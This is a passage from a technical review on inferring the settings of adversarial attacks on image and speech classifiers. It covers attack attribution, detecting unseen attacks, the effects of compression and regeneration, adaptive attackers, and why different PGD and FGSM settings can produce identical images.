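Estimates of the ratio carried over well to a new kind of victim but were barely better than guessing for an unseen attack. Part of the failure may be because the attack left out was C&W, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works. Its recordings may therefore be concentrated at the high ratios, where the levels are hardest to tell apart. The result still suggests that an estimate of size won't work for every attack.

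In *AdvEst*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) estimated the perturbation before classifying the attack, by restoring the clean recording and subtracting it from the attacked one. Training the classifier on true perturbations and testing it on estimated ones raised accuracy on known attacks from 92.2% to 96.3%, while training on the estimates lowered it to 90.8%. When the task was to decide whether two unseen C&W attacks used the same method, the equal error rate fell from 36.5% to 29.0%. It was still 26.2% with the true perturbations, so most of the remaining error came from the classifier rather than the estimate.

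### Recognising that an attack is new

Open-set recognition means detecting that an input belongs to none of the known classes, which a classifier with a fixed list of attacks cannot do. When Guo and colleagues included clean photographs, their system correctly classified 99.8% of ImageNet pictures, either by attack or as clean. This doesn't solve the problem of new attacks, because the network had also trained on clean pictures. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest a training loss designed for unknown classes but leave it to later work.

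The speech researchers tested this with unseen C&W attacks. Villalba and colleagues' system separated these from known attacks with an equal error rate of 19%, when every recording was an attack. In the later work by Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, estimating the perturbation reduced the error rate from 21.4% to 9.1%. The estimate worked better than the true perturbation, which gave 17.0%. Their denoiser had not been trained on C&W attacks either, and it may have made characteristic errors on those recordings that helped distinguish them from known attacks.

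When the test included clean recordings, the error rate was 38.0%, not far from guessing. Unseen C&W attacks resembled clean speech more than they resembled the known attacks. A defender would first need to remove the clean recordings with a detector that works even on the attacks that are easiest to miss.

Detectors tend to handle new attacks better than attribution methods do. *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification* (Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues, 2024) left one attack at a time out of a detector's training data. When tested on both clean recordings and the omitted attack, the detector was 95.5% accurate for FGSM and 85.3% for ℓ2 C&W. The paper also reports 86.5% accuracy in identifying eight known attacks and 72.3% in identifying four victim models, but it did not test identification on attacks left out of training.

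Image detectors can also recognize attacks they were not trained on. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained only on FGSM that averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) was trained on two gradient-based attacks and reached 97.5% on C&W. One explanation, from *NeuroTrace* (2026), which looks for attacks in the victim model's internal activity, is that different attacks disturb that activity in similar ways. These similarities help a detector but are no use for telling attacks apart, so good detection of unseen attacks is not evidence that a defender can infer their settings.

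Research on AI-generated images suggests what open-set attribution might achieve. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a classifier trained on images from 17 generators and also tested on images from 10 new ones. It identified the known generators with 95.8% accuracy, and its confidence was a fairly good indicator of whether a generator was new. It did worst on modified versions of known generators, which it confidently attributed to a closely related generator.

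An attack classifier could easily make the same mistake with a modified version of PGD. This would do little harm to an estimate of the radius, since most variants keep the perturbation within the same limit, but it could make an estimate of the step size meaningless. AutoPGD, the main component of AutoAttack, changes its step size as it runs, so it has no single α to find.

Giving a less specific answer can reduce such errors. *ReLATE+* (2025), a system for data recorded over time, sorts attacks into two broad groups instead of naming them. But its second group combines DeepFool, Boundary Attack and others with quite different settings, so a defender who knows only that an attack is in that group can't tell which settings to estimate. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in naming eight specific attacks on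 classifiers of network traffic, but states that the result doesn't apply to other attacks.

Vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, are a newer target. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the attacker follows the gradient of a loss based on how well a picture matches phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The update rules for FGSM and PGD don't change, so their radius and step size should leave the usual traces in the image, and the attacks measured by Khanmohammadi and colleagues did reach their radius exactly. No study appears to have tried attack attribution for vision-language models, so it is unknown whether a network trained on attacks against ordinary classifiers would recognise these traces.

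### Compressed, resized and regenerated pictures

Many websites process uploaded images, which can alter the perturbation before the defender examines it. Neither Nicholson and Emanuele nor Yao and colleagues tested re-saved or resized images. The likely effects on the radius are easy to work out for simple cases.

Suppose FGSM changes each pixel in a flat patch of a picture by 3 levels, and a website then halves the picture's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. The averaged changes are 0, ±1.5 or ±3. If the signs in a block are independent, only one pixel in eight still differs by 3 levels, and the typical change falls to 1.5. A defender who estimated the radius from the overall strength of the noise would get half the true value. Repeated reductions would soon make the perturbation smaller than the rounding error.

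The JPEG fingerprint can disappear if the attacked image was saved as a JPEG before it reached the defender. In the earlier example, an attack raised the strength of a wave pattern from 40 to 47, and compression with a rounding step of 10 gave 50. If the defender receives the compressed file, it already contains 50. Compressing it again at the same quality gives 50 again, so the residual is zero, even though the file now differs from the original by 10 and the attacker changed it by only 7. The fingerprint works best when the attacked image has never been a JPEG, which was the case Nicholson and Emanuele studied.

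Ordinary editing can also change a picture as much as an attack does. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared pictures using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's features. An attack at 8/255 gave an average difference of 0.067. Cropping the picture by two pixels and resizing it gave 0.074, while saving it as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. This suggests that light compression would interfere with an estimate less than a small crop would, although LPIPS measures how different the pictures look, not how much of the attack survives.

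Passing an image through an image generator may remove the perturbation altogether. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's gpt-image-1 was told to reproduce 25 images, each in clean and altered versions. The perturbation was no longer detectable in the output. The paper's proposed explanation is that the generator first converts an image into a limited set of codes, and that changes too small to see usually leave the codes the same. If so, no later analysis could recover the settings.

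A defender could prepare for milder processing by applying it to the training images. A network would then learn what the marks look like after resizing or compression, but this training could not restore marks that the processing had erased.

### Attackers who respond to the defender

Random settings, as in the speech experiments, are a mild form of adaptation, because the attacker isn't trying to fool the attribution system. An adaptive attacker knows how that system works and designs the perturbation to mislead it while still fooling the victim. Nicholson and Emanuele say they did not test their method against such attackers. *NeuroTrace* does not test against them either, even for the easier task of detection.

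An attacker who adapts to the estimator would probably succeed at first. The classifiers that estimate the radius are neural networks, with the same weakness to small perturbations as the victim. The steganographic rounding of Bonnet and colleagues hid most PGD images from a detector that had not trained on it, which shows how quickly such a system can fail when the marks an attack leaves in the pixels change.

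Attackers may also avoid a familiar trace without trying to, because they chose a different attack for other reasons. Yao and colleagues tested two variants of PGD that attackers use because they transfer better between models. With the estimated perturbation at 8/255, the network inferred the victim's properties with 82.5% and 81.9% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for ordinary PGD. However, neither variant was designed to hide anything. If an attacker deliberately changed the attack, how well the defender could recover would depend on how many examples of the new attack they could obtain and label. Captured images can't be labeled unless their settings are already known, so the defender would have to work out how the attack was made, reproduce it with known settings, and train on the resulting images.

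## Can different settings produce the same attack, and does that matter to the defender?

Some settings can't be inferred because other settings would have produced exactly the same image. This is called non-identifiability, and a defender can't overcome it with a better network or more training data.

### An exact case

The weighted-sum cat classifier gives the simplest example, because its gradient is the same at every point. Let w be the gradient of whatever the attacker wants to increase. PGD started from the clean image then pushes each pixel in the same direction at every step, until the pixel reaches the radius and stays there. If no pixel runs into 0 or 255, the finished perturbation is

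δ = min(ε, Kα) · sign(w).

The four attacks in this table therefore produce the same image. All values except K are in grey levels.

| Attack | ε | α | K | Kα | Change to each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| PGD | 8 | 3 | 50 | 150 | 8 |
| FGSM | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that sign(w) is the most damaging direction against a linear model under an ℓ∞ limit. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) later proved that FGSM finds the best attack on such a model in one step, so PGD cannot improve on it.

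A defender who has the clean image and the model, and finds a change of 8 levels, can still infer that both ε and Kα are at least 8 and that one of them is exactly 8, but can't tell from the image which one.

A defender can learn more if the attack uses a random start. Suppose that ε = 8, α = 1 and K = 10, and that each pixel starts at a random offset between −8 and 8. A pixel that starts at −8 and moves up ten times ends at 2, while one that starts at −2 or above ends at 8. No pixel changes by less than 2 levels, which is Kα − ε. With 12 steps the smallest change would be 4, so a defender who knew δ could work out Kα. With 16 or more steps, every pixel reaches the limit, and the defender can no longer work out Kα from δ.

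The formula assumes that the signs in w never change, which always holds for a linear model with two classes. With three or more, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a mixture of the classes' weights, and the mixture shifts as the model's probabilities change. Different settings can then give different images even though the model is linear.

### Why curved models separate some of these attacks

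In a neural network the gradient changes as the image moves, so some pixels change direction during the attack. A pixel that the first two attacks in the table push up for five steps and then down ends at 0 after ten steps and at 2 after eight. FGSM, which computes the gradient only once, leaves it at 8. The two PGD attacks follow the same path for eight steps, because neither can exceed a change of 8 in that time, so only the last two steps of the longer attack can distinguish them.

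*Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that FGSM and PGD produce the same training images if they push in the same directions and use the whole radius, and that curvature along the FGSM direction makes them differ. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring this agreement by the cosine similarity between the FGSM perturbation and that of a ten-step PGD attack. If both attacks change every pixel by exactly ε, a cosine of 0.6 means they push 20% of the pixels in opposite directions.

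*Batch-in-Batch* (2024) gives indirect evidence that one-step attacks and ten-step PGD often differ in practice. It follows two CIFAR-10 models during adversarial training, one trained on one-step attacks and the other on ten-step PGD. As training went on, ten-step PGD came to fool both models much more often than a one-step attack did, so the two attacks can't have been producing the same images. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* found that the loss is more linear after PGD training, which should bring the attacks closer together, but the results for the PGD-trained model suggest that training on ten-step PGD is not enough to make them the same.

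### How long attacks lose their step count

Running PGD for long enough can hide the step count again, even on a curved model. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that PGD run to convergence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly ends at corners of the allowed region, where each pixel has changed by exactly ε or −ε. The sizes of the pixel changes then look like those from FGSM, with no gaps that would reveal α. The signs of the changes may still depend on α and K, since an attack on a curved model could end at many different corners.

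Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that different step counts can give exactly the same image. When PGD uses a fixed step size and no random start, each step depends only on the current perturbation, so if it returns to an earlier perturbation, it repeats the same steps forever. They often saw it alternate between two perturbations at the edge of the allowed region. If the alternation has begun by step 100, then 100 steps and 1,000 steps give the same image, and 101 steps give the other one.

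They ran attacks of up to 1,000 steps on 12 adversarially trained models, with α = ε/4. On eight of the models, a typical unsuccessful attack started repeating itself in fewer than 100 steps. On two others, most unsuccessful attacks used all 1,000 steps without repeating.

The step size may still be recoverable despite this repetition. In one example on CIFAR-10, the signs of successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.7, so about 15% of the pixel values changed direction at every step. Each of those values must have alternated between two levels α apart, while the other 85% stayed at the limit. A defender with the exact δ might therefore find α, but could learn only whether K was odd or even.

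These repeating attacks had all failed to fool the model, and a defender is usually more interested in successful attacks. Doldo and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, so their experiment doesn't show how often successful attacks would have started to repeat if they had continued.

### Attacks that stop before their limits

Stopping at the first success also makes different settings equivalent. On an ordinary ResNet50, with ε = 4 and α = 1, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of only three steps to fool the model. If the attack stopped after three steps, the image would be the same for any K of 3 or more. No pixel would have moved more than 3 levels, so any radius of 3 or more would also give the same image if α stayed at 1.

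Whether an attack stops early depends on the software. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD programs in Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox don't check for success along the way, so they run every step the user asked for. Other attacks do check:

- *PGD-Imp* (2024) describes an attack designed to be hard to see. In its later steps, once the changes are large enough to survive rounding, it stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer.
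- *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) uses a version of PGD in which K is only a maximum. A second setting, τ, controls how far the attack continues after the model first gives a wrong answer. With τ = K it becomes ordinary PGD.
- *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) changes the radius during the attack, lowering it when the image fools the model and raising it when it doesn't. The final radius reflects the image's distance from the class boundary, and the attacker never chose it.

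### Nominal and effective settings

The nominal setting is the number the attacker gave the program, while the effective setting describes what the program did to a particular image. In the ResNet50 example, the nominal radius is 4 and the nominal step count could be 1,000, but the effective radius and step count are both 3. An image can contain evidence of a nominal setting only if that setting affected the result.

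Researchers usually train and test their networks on nominal settings, which can make a network look worse than it is. If two equally common settings always produce the same image, no network can be right about more than half of those images. Scoring the estimates against the effective settings would avoid penalizing the network for failing to tell identical images apart.

Several images from the same attacker make the radius easier to estimate, because the largest effective radius among them gets closer to the nominal one. Suppose an attacker uses ε = 4 and α = 1 and stops each attack once it succeeds, and 30% of images need four or more steps. A single image then has a 30% chance of showing the full radius, while the chance that at least one of ten images shows it is 97%. More images would not reveal a step limit of 1,000 if every attack succeeded within ten steps.

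### When whole attackers are indistinguishable

*SHERLOC*, by Choi and colleagues, extends the problem from one program's settings to the whole attacker. It describes an attacker by their knowledge (the model they think the defender uses), capability (the changes they can make) and objective (the result they want).

For a linear model, each of these is a matrix. The attacker believes that an input x produces the outputs Mx, so a change δ moves the outputs by Mδ. A matrix W sets how much the attacker cares about each output, and a matrix C sets how costly it is to change the input in each direction. With a budget c, the attacker chooses δ to

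maximise δᵀMᵀWMδ, subject to δᵀCδ ≤ c².

If the limit on changes is the same in every direction, this is an ℓ2 attack with radius c. The framework has no step size or step count because it assumes that the attacker finds the best possible δ.

Choi and colleagues state a theorem for linear models: take any observed attack, fix any two of the three parts of the attacker, and some choice of the third will make that attack optimal. A model with two inputs and two outputs shows how this can happen. Suppose that each output simply equals one input, and that the attacker moved the first input by 2 and left the second alone. At least three attackers would have done this:

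- One cares more about the first output than the second, and can make any change with a Euclidean length of up to 2.
- One cares equally about both outputs, but can move the first input by up to 2 and the second by only 1.
- One cares equally about both outputs and can make any change of length 2, but wrongly believes that the first output is twice as sensitive as the second.

The differences matter if the defender then blocks all changes to the first input. The attacker with the uneven limits could move the second input by only 1, but either of the others could move it by 2.

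### How the proof works

The proof is easiest when the defender can choose the capability C. Choi and colleagues set C = MᵀWM, so the attacker's limit and goal are the same quantity. Every change that reaches the limit, including the observed change δ, is then optimal. This explains δ only weakly, because infinitely many other attacks are just as good. Adding a penalty to C for movement at right angles to δ strengthens the explanation by making δ and −δ the only optimal attacks, provided that δ changes the outputs.

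If the defender makes no assumption about what the attacker knew, the defender can suppose that the attacker believed the target model was one that responds most strongly to the observed change. The paper constructs such a model with the singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that a matrix stretches most.

When the objective is free, the defender looks for weights W that make the observed change the most valuable one. The proof for this case works only if M is invertible, which requires as many outputs as inputs. A linear classifier for MNIST has 784 inputs and 10 outputs. If its M and C are fixed, every optimal attack lies in a space of at most 10 dimensions out of 784, so most perturbations aren't optimal under any objective. This part of the theorem therefore doesn't hold for every linear model, and a defender who knew an attacker's model and limits could rule out many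 attacks on an image classifier.

### Reproducing the attack without finding the attacker

SHERLOC doesn't try to pick out the one true attacker. It searches for any attacker who would have produced the observed changes. Given k clean inputs xᵢ and the changes δᵢ made to them, it chooses the knowledge, capability and objective that minimise

Σᵢ ‖δᵢ − δ*(xᵢ; knowledge, capability, objective)‖₂,

where δ* is the best attack for that hypothetical attacker. Each step of the search therefore involves solving k attack problems. For a linear model there is a formula for δ*, but for most other models the defender has to run an attack every time.

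Choi and colleagues score reconstruction and recovery separately. Reconstruction measures how well the inferred attacker reproduces the observed attacks, and recovery measures how close the inferred matrices are to the true ones. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the defender's initial guess. A negative recovery score means the estimate is further from the truth than that guess.

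Reconstruction scored at least 0.95 on synthetic data in every case tested. The table gives the recovery scores. The polynomial models are of degree two, and a dash means no test.

| Number of inputs | Linear: capability | Linear: objective | Linear: knowledge | Polynomial: capability | Polynomial: objective | Polynomial: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02–0.34 |
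| 4 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46–0.50 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64–0.72 |

The linear capability scores are low even though they come from SHERLOC+, a version that gives the defender the eigenvalues of C. The eigenvalues specify how far the attacker can move along each of a set of perpendicular directions, but not which directions those are.

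The score probably falls because one attack provides too few numbers to determine the directions. With two input dimensions, the directions depend on a single angle, which one observed attack is enough to find. With 16 dimensions, they depend on 120 numbers, but the attack provides only 16. Attacking more examples doesn't help, because the best attack on a linear model is the same for every example.

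For a polynomial model, the best attack depends on the input, so each new attack can add evidence. This probably explains the near-perfect recovery of the attacker's capability and objective. The attacker's knowledge was harder to recover, and observing more attacks barely helped.

The good results for capability didn't carry over to real data. With polynomial models, the capability score was between 0.19 and 0.49 on pen-recorded handwritten digits and −4.4 on a breast cancer dataset. Reconstruction and recovery differed most clearly with linear models on real data. On the breast cancer data and a dataset on energy use, SHERLOC reproduced the attacks perfectly, but its estimates of the attacker were much worse than the initial guess.

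An earlier version of the paper also tested a small neural network on the pen digits, using one observed attack at a time. In 84% of trials, the inferred attacker's best attack was closer to the true attacker's than the initial guess was, but the median reduction in error was only 25%, compared with 99% for linear regression. Even reproducing the attack, the easier task, was therefore much harder on a simple network than on linear regression.

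### What an inexact attacker is good for

Choi and colleagues then tested whether the inferred attackers were useful for defence. They retrained the models with an added term that penalises vulnerability to the inferred attacker. They report that this gave about 90% to 100% of the robustness gain they got from using the true attacker.

That summary best fits the tests on inferring the attacker's knowledge, where the share was 89% to 100%. For the objective, it ranged from 72% to 105%. The results for capability, the part most like a perturbation radius, can't be interpreted this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a defender can use the wrong attacker and still train a good defence, but it provides little evidence about using the wrong radius.

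Inferring the wrong attacker can be good enough for this kind of training, because two attackers who make the same changes to the inputs give the same training data. The defender doesn't need to know why the attacker made those changes. The argument is weaker if the attacker adapts to the retrained model, because attackers who behaved identically before may then behave differently, as in the example with two inputs.

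The same applies to the PGD attacks on the linear model. A defender who sees a change of 8 levels can retrain against changes of that size without knowing whether the attacker used ε = 8 with ten steps or ε = 100 with eight. The retraining protects equally well against both attacks if their settings stay the same. But if both attackers switch to 20 steps, the one with ε = 8 still changes each pixel by 8 levels, while the one with ε = 100 changes it by 20. The defender would then have trained for too small a radius against the second attacker, and could not have predicted this from the original adversarial image.

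Prior knowledge can help the defender choose between settings that explain an image equally well. Radii near 8/255 are common in public experiments and a radius of 100/255 is very rare, so 8/255 is the better guess. The earlier version of SHERLOC did this explicitly, starting from a probability distribution over attackers and looking for the most probable one. This method is likely to get an unusual attacker wrong, though, because it resolves ties in favor of more probable attackers.

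The ambiguity does more harm when a defender wants to identify the person or group behind an attack than when they want to build a defence, which can work with any attacker who fits the evidence. If one group always uses ten steps and its rivals always use eight, an image that both settings would produce doesn't help the defender tell which of them made it.

SHERLOC is still far from working on ordinary photographs. It needs the clean inputs and assumes that the defender knows the attacker's mathematical form and has to find only the values in the matrices. Its synthetic tests used at most 16 inputs, while even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values. It also assumes that attackers find the best possible attack, and the earlier version calls attackers' failure to do so its most critical limitation. That assumption leaves no evidence for inferring the step size α and step count K,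 which show only in the ways that a real attack falls short of the best one.
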